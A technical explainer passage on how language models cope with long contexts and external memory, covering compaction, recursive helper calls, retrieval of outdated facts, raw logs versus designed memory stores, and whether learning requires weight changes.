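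Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, looked for what makes one long-text question harder than another. They collected 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the evidence needed to answer each one. They then measured how spread out it was:

dispersion = unneeded text between the first and last pieces of evidence / all unneeded text

Qin and colleagues found that longer texts lowered scores sharply when the relevant evidence was dispersed and hardly at all when it was in one place. In a 100,000-token report with two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, the dispersion is about 0.01 if 1,000 tokens separate the passages and 1 if they are at opposite ends of the report. Scores also fell when a question needed more evidence or more consecutive steps of reasoning. They tested four models, none of which was among the largest.

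The usable length of a window therefore depends on the task as well as the model. In the GraphWalks test, the model gets a prompt that lists links between points. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on million-token prompts when it had to find the points that link directly to a given one. When it had to follow links outwards over several steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

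### Distracting and contradictory text

Extra text can lower accuracy even when everything fits in the context window. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) separated the effect of the extra text's content from the effect of length by keeping the prompt length fixed and varying only the extra text. Each prompt contained a question, one passage with the answer, and enough other passages to reach a set length of up to 128,000 tokens. Some of the other passages were harmless, either random Wikipedia passages or repeated sentences such as "The grass is green". The rest were misleading because they were on the question's topic but did not contain the answer. Gao and colleagues raised the misleading share from 0 to 100 percent, with 200 questions for each setting.

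The first misleading passages did most of the harm. In one set of 128,000-token prompts, 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance came as the share of misleading passages rose from 0 to 10 percent. If every misleading passage did equal harm, that figure would be 10 percent.

This may be because a misleading passage resembles the question, so its tokens get high scores, and the exponential in the attention formula turns a moderately higher score into a much larger weight. Suppose a misleading passage attracts 30 times as much attention as a harmless one. The attention left for the correct passage then falls by about 74 percent when a tenth of the passages are misleading, and by only a little more, 97 percent, when all of them are. Removing half the misleading passages would therefore recover very little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by making the prompt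 shorter. Their main examples are small or older models, so the losses may be milder in the newest ones.

Contradictions can do more damage than distractions. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt contains a sentence giving a number and 50 other sentences. When the other sentences used a different label, such as "backup code", the model always found the right number. Accuracy fell to 67 percent when one of them repeated the true sentence with only the number changed, and to 33 percent when two did, though there were only 15 trials per setting. If nothing else marked the true sentence, a careful human could only have guessed, and would have been right 50 and 33 percent of the time. An agent's history often contains old and new versions of the same fact, so these need dates or labels.

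Training can also reduce the harm from irrelevant text in the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant documents to the prompt lowered a model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 percent. Training the model on questions surrounded by irrelevant text cut the loss to 10 percent.

### Making room in the window

Software can keep a long job within the window in several ways, which differ in what they remove:

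| Method | What stays in the window | What leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The most recent text | Everything older, including the user's instructions unless the program protects them |
| Clearing tool output | The record of what the agent did | The contents of old files, searches and test results |
| Compaction | A summary | Every detail that the summary omits |
| Delegation | A helper's answer | The helper's reading and reasoning |
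| Recursive calls | Code and short previews of its results | The document itself, which stays in a variable |

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens, is the simplest way to handle a history longer than the context window. With a 50,000-token window and a 500,000-token history, the model sees the last tenth. This suits tasks where only the latest position matters, as in Li and Wang's Sokoban example, but it drops important instructions along with old error messages.

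Clearing tool output is more selective. The program deletes the text of a file that the agent read an hour ago but keeps a line recording that the agent read it. The agent can open the file again, but it may not be able to repeat a measurement of something that has since changed. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) proposes a version in which the agent labels the parts of its work as it goes, so that the program can remove finished parts without summarising them.

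The most common method is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Agents often compact well before the window is full because accuracy declines as the context gets longer, according to *Slipstream* (2026).

Belcak and colleagues tested compaction on six sets of programming, research and tool-use tasks, with context limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Each new window began with the original task and a summary of the earlier work. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that short windows would cut the cost of the work by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

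These tasks were not always long, however. On the two programming benchmarks for which Belcak and colleagues give window lengths, the typical task took up only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens with its full history, so the looser limits would rarely have mattered. A better test is their extreme version, in which the agent updates a written state after every single action and then starts with a fresh window:

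| | Full history | Fresh window after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, fixing reported software bugs | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, command-line tasks | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixing reported software bugs | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command-line tasks | 87.6% | 84.3% |

The typical task now needed at most 7,000 to 9,000 tokens at a time, and accuracy barely fell. This method may work especially well for programming, because the files the agent has edited already record much of its progress. An agent negotiating a contract by telephone would have no such record outside its context window.

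Results on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, show how much carrying work forward can matter. The benchmark gives an agent unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules it must discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the default harness and 99.9 percent with one from OpenAI, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. The second run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both runs used the same model, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from that of compaction.

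### What a summary can lose

Compaction can give two different histories the same summary, and the agent then can't answer a question that depends on the difference. The earlier proof about summarising systems relies on this same weakness. *KVMem* (2026) adds that no summary is sure to keep the details that will matter unless they are known in advance.

The summariser can also make mistakes. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model tends to write short and inconsistent summaries when it has to compress 96,000 tokens at once. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 summarising prompts from widely used agents and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps as well as a record of events. The next window then mixes plans that the summariser made up with results that the agent observed, without marking which is which. The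 proposed remedy is to check each summary entry against the full history before deleting that history, and to remove any entry the history doesn't support.

A company might ask an agent with a 50,000-token window to rewrite its payment software. The code, documents and test results come to 500,000 tokens. If instructions, the current summary and the agent's own writing take up 20,000 tokens, each window has room for 30,000 tokens of material, so the agent needs 17 windows. Together, these windows require about a sixth as many attention comparisons as one 500,000-token window.

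In the second window, the agent reads a note that the software stores amounts in cents, except for the Tokyo office, which stores whole yen. In the summary, this becomes "amounts are stored in cents". In the fourteenth window, the agent writes a report generator that divides every amount by 100, so all the Tokyo figures come out 100 times too small, and nothing in the window reveals the mistake.

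A better summary in the second window might not have been enough, because the detail had to survive twelve rounds of summarising before the agent needed it. If each round has a 95 percent chance of keeping the detail, the chance that it survives all twelve is 0.95¹² ≈ 54 percent.

Rereading the source solves the problem if the agent knows where to look. Suppose the summary includes the line "amounts are stored in cents; see the currency notes for exceptions" and gives the file name. Before writing the report generator, the agent opens the file and reads the relevant 300 tokens. The summary no longer has to contain the exception, only a reminder that one exists. A rule that the agent must check the source before changing any calculation would also work. A test with a Tokyo payment would work too, since its failure would prompt the agent to reread the file.

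Some information exists only in the conversation. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and later needs the result of one particular toss. Recording 10,000 fair tosses takes 10,000 bits, but a 500-token summary can hold at most about 8,300 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so no summary of that length can preserve every possible sequence. If the program saves every message to a file, the agent can look up the toss it needs.

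Agents have started to work this way. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can now let GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI added this because repeatedly compacting the context could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. Memory stores that last between sessions extend the same idea.

Selective reading also works when the long text is available from the start. Belcak and colleagues stored long documents as files and let the agent search them and open parts of them, instead of putting everything in the prompt. Across seven benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +40 points for Opus 4.5 and from +1 to +30.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some documents exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so the largest gains may partly reflect unequal access to the text. The agent could also search and process the text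 with command-line tools, while Yen and colleagues' models could not use such tools for state tracking.

### Fresh copies and recursive calls

An agent can also give part of a job to a fresh copy of the model. To find out which of 40 contracts allow early cancellation, it could send each contract to a separate copy and ask for a one-line answer. Its own window then receives 40 lines instead of 40 contracts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack. The model pauses one task, opens a clean window for a subtask, solves it there, and returns only the answer to the task above. While working on a subtask, the model may open another in the same way.

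The parent task receives only what the helper includes in its report. If one contract has an odd clause about liability, a helper asked only about cancellation may leave it out. A model that has to write a separate request for each subtask is also limited in how many it can hand out.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, remove that limit by having the model write code that makes the requests. Their system works as follows:

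1. The program stores the whole document as a variable. It tells the model how long the document is and shows it a short piece from the beginning.
2. The model writes code to search the document or cut it into slices.
3. The code can send each slice to another copy of the model, in a loop if necessary, and store the answers in new variables.
4. The model sees only a short preview of anything the code prints. It continues until it has put its answer in a variable called Final.

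Nothing from the document is lost, though a helper may still misread its part. The answer can also be longer than the window, because the code can assemble it from many pieces.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 272,000-token window, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the helpers. The questions in CodeQA are about a collection of program files, and those in BrowseComp+ have answers spread over several documents out of 1,000. OOLONG requires labelling and counting almost every item in the text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of items. All scores are out of 100.

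| | CodeQA (up to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp+ (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Document as a variable, no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Document as a variable, with helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
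| Same, with up to three levels of helpers | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the two search tasks, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the window, and an ordinary coding agent with a file does as well as the recursive system. Helpers matter when the model has to interpret nearly every line. The OOLONG-Pairs result is the most striking because GPT-5 alone scored almost zero, even though the texts fill only about an eighth of its window. These results may understate how well compaction works, since Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries.

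The recursive system was often no more expensive. It cost 99 cents per BrowseComp+ question on average, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once. A few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer cost much more than the rest.

The method can also lower scores. Without helpers, Qwen3-Coder scored 36 on OOLONG. It scored 48 with one level of helpers but only 26 with two, because it often wrote faulty code and its helpers did the same. On a set of mathematics problems that required long reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 26 percent alone and 5.6 percent in the recursive system. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide up the problems, the recursive system's score rose to 32 percent.

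### Training models to work in pieces

Most of these systems use models trained on continuous text and conversations. A model might do better if its training included the interruptions. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, training it to continue the same job through repeated compactions. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their recursive system. Although the examples came from other tasks, the training raised Qwen3-8B's scores in that system by a median of 28 percent and made it more than three times as fast.

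Delethink, a training method from 2025, applies the idea to a single chain of thought. The model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program clears the window except for the question and the last part of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, so the model learns to write down, before each cut, what it will need afterward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way to reason for 24,000 tokens did at least as well as one trained with all 24,000 tokens in its window.

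Belcak and colleagues suggest going further and training models to work entirely from a written state. Such a model would read the state, take one action, observe the result, write a new state and start again with an empty window. They have not trained one, but their results with fresh windows show that existing models can work this way on programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored two or three points lower when it did.

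### The comparison with human working memory

People manage with a working memory far smaller than any of these context windows. Working memory is the information a person can hold in mind and use. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, or about five in reverse order.

By this measure, language models are far superior to people. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave standard psychological tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, and they usually beat people at remembering items while checking sums or sentences in between. Reversing 15 digits was harder for the models, whose accuracy ranged from 0 to 83 percent, but people can hardly do it at all. The models performed roughly like humans on the n-back test, where the task is to say whether the current item matches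 the one n steps earlier.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave 17 models a conversation in which the user asks for a secret number from 1 to 10 and the model replies that it has thought of one. They then asked whether the number was 1, and in separate runs whether it was 2, 3 and so on, 200 times for each number. Someone who really had a number in mind and answered honestly would say yes to exactly one of the ten. The ten rates of "yes" should therefore add up to 1:

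p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

For most models the total was close to 0, because they nearly always answered no. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, at 1.085, but this seems to have been luck, because its total was 2.18 when the secret number was between 1 and 3.

The two studies measured different things. In the digit tests, every digit stays in the window, where the model can attend to it at any time. This is like repeating 50 digits from a sheet of paper, which is easy for people too. In the number test, the number isn't written anywhere in the window. The experimenters also wrote the reply saying that the model had chosen a number, so the model may never have chosen one.

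A transformer might still be able to keep a secret number. The same text always produces the same internal computation, so the network could arrive at 7 each time it processed the conversation and answer accordingly. Ordinary training does little to encourage this skill, and a model doesn't need it if it can write the number in a private note and see the note at the next turn.

A second experiment by Huang, Sun and colleagues is weaker evidence about hidden memory. They asked GPT-4o to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. But it also contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games when every question named the object, so most of the contradictions had a cause other than having to remember the object.

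Having a large working memory is also different from being able to control attention and switch between rules. De Langis and colleagues gave the models a card-sorting test in which the player must work out the sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning. People usually get 70 to 80 percent right, and all the models did much worse, even when the prompt explained a good strategy. The models also did worse than people on a test of responding to the middle letter in a row while ignoring its neighbours. People with larger working memories tend to do better on such tests, but models with larger working memories did not. Two small reasoning models improved on the letter test but not on the card test.

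The models in that study were small and are now old. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where the player also has to infer rules from results, suggests that the best current systems have overcome much of this weakness.

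## Notes and retrieval: memory kept outside the model

External memory is any text or data that a program keeps outside the model and can put back in the context window. An agent that can reread its files doesn't need a perfect summary. The memory can grow as large as the disk, so the hard parts are choosing what to fetch and keeping the contents accurate.

### One write and one read

Suppose a sports editor mentions to an assistant that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for the team Bora-Hansgrohe. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, describes how the memory service Mem0 would store this and use it later:

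1. The program sends the new exchange to a language model, which extracts short facts that make sense on their own, such as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe".
2. An embedding model, a separate network, turns each fact into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores the list with the text.
3. Months later, the editor asks which team Sagan rides for now. The program embeds the question and looks for the stored embeddings closest to it.
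4. The program puts the few closest facts into the prompt with the question.

The model then reads the facts like any other text in its window. Five facts of 20 tokens each take up 100 tokens, however large the store is.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how a search can go wrong. Suppose that Sagan has since changed teams, that the store holds both facts, and that the embedding of the editor's question is (3, 4):

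| Stored fact | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe (old) | (5, 12) | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies (new) | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| The editor's dentist is in Leeds | (12, −5) | 16/65 = 0.25 |

The search correctly ranks the dentist last but puts the old team first, because both facts about Sagan match the question almost equally well and the formula does not account for time. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this kind of search on 468 real facts that had changed, and the search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions.

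Keyword search needs no embeddings. BM25, the standard formula, scores a stored text higher for containing a query word if few other texts contain that word. It will find an invoice number that embeddings might not distinguish from similar ones, but it can miss a note that uses a different word for the same thing. On Murshed's questions it did slightly worse than embeddings, ranking an outdated version first 59 percent of the time. The simplest method is to keep plain text files and search them with grep, a program that prints every line matching a pattern. Other systems store facts as a graph of people, things and relations. One of these, Graphiti, records the dates when each fact was valid, according to *IFCMemoryBench* (2026).

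### Designs from 2023 and their successors

The first agents with long-term memory mostly used a vector store, a database searched by embedding. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), such a store can hold millions of records but loses the relationships between them, so a program can look up what is most similar to an event but not what caused it.

MemGPT was modeled on operating systems and treated the context window as a computer's RAM, as in Millidge's comparison. Outside the window, it kept a searchable record of past messages and an archive indexed by embedding. The model called functions to bring text into the window and to edit a small block of notes that always stayed there.

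Generative Agents, the game-world simulation with scored memories, added a step called reflection. Once enough important events had built up, the program had the model write general questions about them, retrieve the relevant memories and write down conclusions. From several records of a character reading late into the night, the model might conclude that the character is devoted to research. The program stored this conclusion with the other memories, so a later search could find it even though no single record of an event contained it.

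Voyager, an agent for the game *Minecraft*, stored skills as programs. When a program worked, Voyager added it to a library with a description. It could then find the program by its description and reuse it in a longer one.

Many current agents keep these ideas but store their memories in ordinary files. Kumar reports that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Letta (whose founders created MemGPT) all let the agent make small edits to its memory with general file tools as it works, and reorganise that memory when the agent is idle. Codex, for example, summarises past sessions in text files. According to the developer blog alexop.dev, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, keeps its facts and skills in plain files and commands, with no vector database.

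Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, the company's successor to reflection, as a research preview in May 2026. A dream reads the memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding new conclusions. It leaves the old store unchanged, so a person can compare the two and reject the new one. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that this cleanup is necessary because a store written bit by bit over many sessions fills up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries.

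### When stored facts change

An obvious remedy for the Sagan error is to fetch the closest matches and put the newest first. Murshed tried this and several other methods, then gave the top five results to a language model to answer the question. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B, a small model:

| Method | Current fact ranked first | Right answers, no dates shown | Right answers, dates shown |
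|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Similarity search, newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Search by name, newest first, old versions kept | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Search by name, newest first, old versions deleted | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Ranking the newest fact first nearly doubled the search score but made the answers worse. The old fact was still in the prompt, just below the new one, and the model may have taken the last statement it read as the current one. When Murshed reversed the order of the results in the prompt, so that the model read the newest fact last, the same ranking improved the answers.

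The last two rows of the table are the best evidence about the cause, because both methods put the same fact first for every question and differ only in whether old versions appear further down. Including the old versions lowered accuracy by 65.6 percentage points. With a second model, GLM-4.6, accuracy fell less, from 97.9 to 68.4 percent. Showing the year next to each fact almost closed the gap for both models. A test of the search alone would have rated the two methods equal, so a memory system should be judged by the answers it leads to.

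Deleting old versions works only if the program detects that two sentences are about the same fact. In another test, Murshed shortened names in later sentences, such as "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". A system that matched full names exactly then ranked the current fact first only 16.9 percent of the time, down from 97.2 percent. A system that treated sentences as being about the same fact if their embeddings were close enough ranked it first 51.3 percent of the time, down from 85.9 percent.

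Existing products can also fail to use information they have stored. Graphiti marked most outdated facts correctly, but its default search didn't use the marks. The default search ranked the current fact first for 34.7 percent of 150 questions. This rose to 83.3 percent when Murshed made the search put facts not marked as outdated first.

Outdated memories can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to pick the right tool for each task, and at one point the right tool changed without notice. After the change, an agent that added memories but never removed any succeeded 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.9 percent for one with no memory. The paper's method, also called TEPA, withdraws memories that stop working, and it succeeded 95.0 percent of the time.

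Suppose an outdated entry in an agent's memory turns up in 60 percent of tasks, and the agent follows it half the time and fails as a result. That lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points, so the memory does net harm unless its other entries raise the rate by more than that.

TEPA records what each memory is about and counts the successes s and failures f that follow from it. It estimates the memory's reliability as

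(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws the memory if the estimate drops below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would be slow, since a memory with four successes would stay in use even after ten failures. TEPA therefore also withdraws a memory whose recent success rate drops below 34 percent, which can happen after three results. It moves withdrawn memories to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover.

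A simpler rule, which replaced the old entry whenever something new worked, did no better than keeping every entry. The agent kept following the old entry, so it seldom found anything new that worked. But a fixed program made the choices in this experiment, and a language model might have noticed the failures and tried something else. In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about facts that later statements corrected. It got 58.3 percent right when everything was kept and 89.0 percent with either TEPA or simple replacement, so simple replacement is enough when someone states the new fact outright.

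In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42 percent of questions about earlier values, because it had overwritten those values. An archive like TEPA's avoids this loss.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rewriting and found more and more changes to the stated timing and certainty of events. For example, one woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it.

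Even a correct and current memory doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the search brought the right value into the prompt in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found that a model with 9 billion parameters chose an outdated value 61 to 66 percent of the time, whether it used one of three memory systems or had the full history in its context window. Improving the memory system may therefore do little for a weak model.

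Researchers have given these problems less attention than search. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting, recovering or deleting it. They say their collection maps the field but is not complete. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from several other surveys, which agree that retrieval is fairly well understood and that resolving conflicts, forgetting and updating are the least solved problems.

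### Raw logs compared with designed memory

Extracting facts, writing summaries and building graphs all require guessing what will matter later. An agent can instead save everything word for word and search it when a question comes up. Kumar, writing for the software vendor Hatchery, reported in December 2026 that agents searching their own event logs matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks. The advantage grew with stronger models, and dreaming added nothing for them. Kumar sees this as an example of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods such as search and learning outperform designs based on human knowledge of a problem.

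Independent tests support part of this. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model a window of 32,768 tokens and trained a separate copy for each kind of memory. In their own design, the agent works from a summary but can use grep to search a complete log of everything it has seen. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Task | Summaries only | MemGPT-style memory | Summary, log and grep |
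|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling exact values from a long stream | 13.9 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| Finding and counting entries in service logs | 6.6 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| Researching three questions in one session | 38.1 | 39.9 | 46.9 |
| Answering questions about an agent's recorded work | 45.2 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

The log helped greatly when the answer was an exact detail, but hardly at all in the last task, where many questions were about causes and changes that a summary can preserve. The gain on the research task is less certain than it appears. Before training, the model scored 45.2 percent with summaries alone and 40.9 percent with the log. Training lowered the summaries-only score, so 45.2 percent remained the best result without the log, and the best result with it was less than two points higher.

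How the agent searches also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, let an agent search unedited chat records by keyword, look at the results and search again. Their search tool shows the messages around each match, can restrict the search to a range of dates and skips conversations that the agent has already seen. It also favours matches from conversations with many relevant messages:

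score = 1 / (60 + rank of the message) + 1 / (60 + rank of its conversation)

A message that ranks tenth but belongs to the top-ranked conversation scores 1/70 + 1/61 ≈ 0.031. The top-ranked message scores 1/61 + 1/80 ≈ 0.029 if its conversation ranks twentieth, so it ends up below the tenth-ranked message.

On six sets of questions, this system averaged 58.2 percent, compared with 53.2 for the best designed memory. Li and colleagues took the scores of the other systems from an earlier paper, which used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. They then used the stronger GPT-5-mini on two small sets of questions about chat histories:

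| System | 50 questions, histories of about 115,000 tokens | 15 questions, histories of about 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No memory system, history in the window | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Best designed memory (STITCH) | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Repeated keyword search, plain tool | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Repeated keyword search, full tool | 93.2% | 89.3% |

With the plain tool, searching raw logs did worse than STITCH on the shorter histories and about as well on the longer ones. The advantage came from the full tool, so the system's careful design is in the search tool rather than the store. The system's lead over one graph-based memory was much larger with GPT-5-mini than with GPT-4o-mini. That fits Kumar's claim about stronger models, though the two comparisons used different questions.

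Keyword search also did well with commercial agents. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions, using Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and a custom agent. When the results went straight into the agent's context window, grep was more accurate with every combination of agent and model.

Designed memories do better on some other tasks. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 kinds of memory with three open models and kept the rest of the software the same. With Qwen3-32B, a graph memory scored 68.3 percent on one set of questions about long conversations, compared with 58.2 for embedding search and 48.7 for keyword search, but the graph memory was 10 to 30 times slower than the simple methods.

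Qwen3-32B did best on simulated household tasks when its memory held short strategies that a model had extracted from past attempts. These strategies raised its success rate from 22.4 percent without memory to 32.1 percent, while keyword search over past attempts gave 21.6 percent. Similarly, the tic-tac-toe agent REAPER gained more from a few general rules than from its reviews of single moves. Retrieving more text helped with questions about conversations but hurt on the household tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws the model's attention away from the current scene and the list of possible actions.

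Li and colleagues let an agent search a raw log repeatedly. None of the 11 memories allowed this, so these results don't refute the case for logs. In *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026), a graph of a software project beat simpler search at every store size. In the largest store, the right record was among the first five results 84 percent of the time with the graph, compared with 60 percent with simpler search. The graph's developers ran this test themselves, and the methods tied on tasks that suit vector search.

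The evidence so far favours keeping the raw log, because storage is cheap and a system can always build summaries, strategies or graphs from it later. Even Kumar recommends adding these on top of the log. The evidence doesn't show that strong models need only a log, since the independent tests with published scores used small or older models. A log also keeps every outdated fact. The system by Li and colleagues had the best scores of any system compared, but it got 62.7 percent of questions right when it had to find the latest version of one fact and only 8.8 percent when it had to combine several updated facts.

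### Whether retrieval is close enough to thinking

*Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay by Steve Newman from the GPT-4 era, argues that no memory store outside the model would be enough for long creative or technical work. Newman divides thinking into selecting the right information and processing it, and considers selection the harder part. Attention solved selection for text in the context window because the network learned how to select during training. Newman argues that long-term memory has to become part of the network and its training in the same way.

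In Newman's main example, a person who has to be at home for a cable technician remembers that the last one had trouble parking, and so asks their spouse to take the car to work. Fixing a cable box has no obvious connection to parking, so the person would not have known to search for it. A search for "technician visit" might just as easily return the last technician's name.

Some of Newman's other objections no longer apply. The vector stores of the time gave the model no way to edit or delete an entry, so finished items would pile up in an agent's to-do list. An agent with a text file can delete them. Newman also expected that teaching models to manage a database would take a major advance in training, and that advance has largely happened. Yang and colleagues jointly trained their model to act, summarise and search its log, with rewards that depended only on the answers. The log stayed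 outside the network, but training built the skill of using it into the weights and raised the model's score on the service-log task from 75.0 to 95.3 percent.

The parking problem is only partly solved. An agent can keep a short index of its notes in the window, or follow a rule to read its notes on earlier visits before it plans a new one. Either would alert the agent to the parking trouble using a few hundred tokens, but only if someone, or the agent itself, had filed the note in the right place. The agents that ignored 25 of 55 correct memories also show that an agent may not use a fact even when it has it in view.

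Another of Newman's examples suggests that building memory into the network would not be certain to solve the problem. A researcher showed a language model a shop's sales figures, which rose only in December, and asked whether an advertisement in early December had caused the rise. The model attributed the rise to the advertisement and did not account for Christmas shopping. It had surely learned about Christmas in training, so that knowledge was in its weights, the most closely integrated memory an LLM has, but the model did not use it in its answer.

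Newman's hardest case is writing a novel over two years, because what the writer decides to remember at the beginning affects how well they can tie things together at the end. Belcak and colleagues found that agents can manage programming tasks with short windows and written notes, but those tasks are far shorter than two years. Memory research has hardly examined anything like the novel. When Huang and colleagues reviewed 52 memory systems, two sets of questions about conversations made up 62 percent of all benchmark use. With a complete log, an agent writing a novel wouldn't have to know in chapter 2 which detail will matter in chapter 30, but it would still have to think of looking for that detail.

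## Learning from experience: whether the weights must change

After six months in a job, an employee remembers more about it and does it better. Stored text clearly helps a language model remember more, but people disagree about whether it can also make the model better at the job or whether the model's weights have to change.

### Six months as a video editor

Everything a language model does depends on the text in its window, w, and its weights, θ:

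P(next token | w; θ)

Learning within the window adds text to w. Notes keep text somewhere else and put some of it into w later. Training changes θ.

Suppose an agent starts work as the video editor of a podcast. On the first morning, the host rejects four of its clips and shows it better versions. The fifth clip is good, because the four corrections are in the window and the model can use what they have in common. The agent has learned without any change to its weights. What it learned lasts as long as the text is kept. Since the output depends only on the text in the window, w, and the weights, θ, putting the same text back the next day restores everything the model had learned.

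But the text would outgrow the context window. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours. At a reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is 15.6 million words, or roughly 21 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 21 times, not counting video. Yen and colleagues also found that models get worse at finding patterns in very long inputs, so the 500th correction may help less than the fifth.

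The agent can note in March that the show has a new logo, where the file is, and why the team stopped using large captions, then look these up in June. Notes can also carry some skill. Short written rules improved REAPER's tic-tac-toe, and short strategies helped Qwen3-32B with household tasks. But a good editor also has a sense of how long a pause should last, and may be unable to put it into words. The agent could store 500 examples instead, but if it retrieves five of them, only those five can guide its edit.

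Training on all 500 clips could change how the model judges every future clip, without it having to look anything up. But the weights are a poor place to store the logo, because they contain no line to delete when the logo changes again, and training on clips might damage some unrelated ability.

| What the editor learns | In the window | In notes | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the new logo is | Exact, until the text leaves | Exact and easy to correct | Unreliable and hard to correct |
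| Why the team dropped large captions | Complete, until the text leaves | Kept if someone recorded the reason | May blur into similar events |
| Which 40 seconds of a long talk will hold viewers | Improves with the examples that fit | Written rules and a few examples | Can reflect every example, if training works |

### The case against frozen weights

The video editor example comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help with the show. In June 2025, Patel (2025) rated them five out of ten at tasks that ought to suit a language model, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Patel still hired people for this work because they examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, while the user of an LLM can only keep rewriting the prompt.

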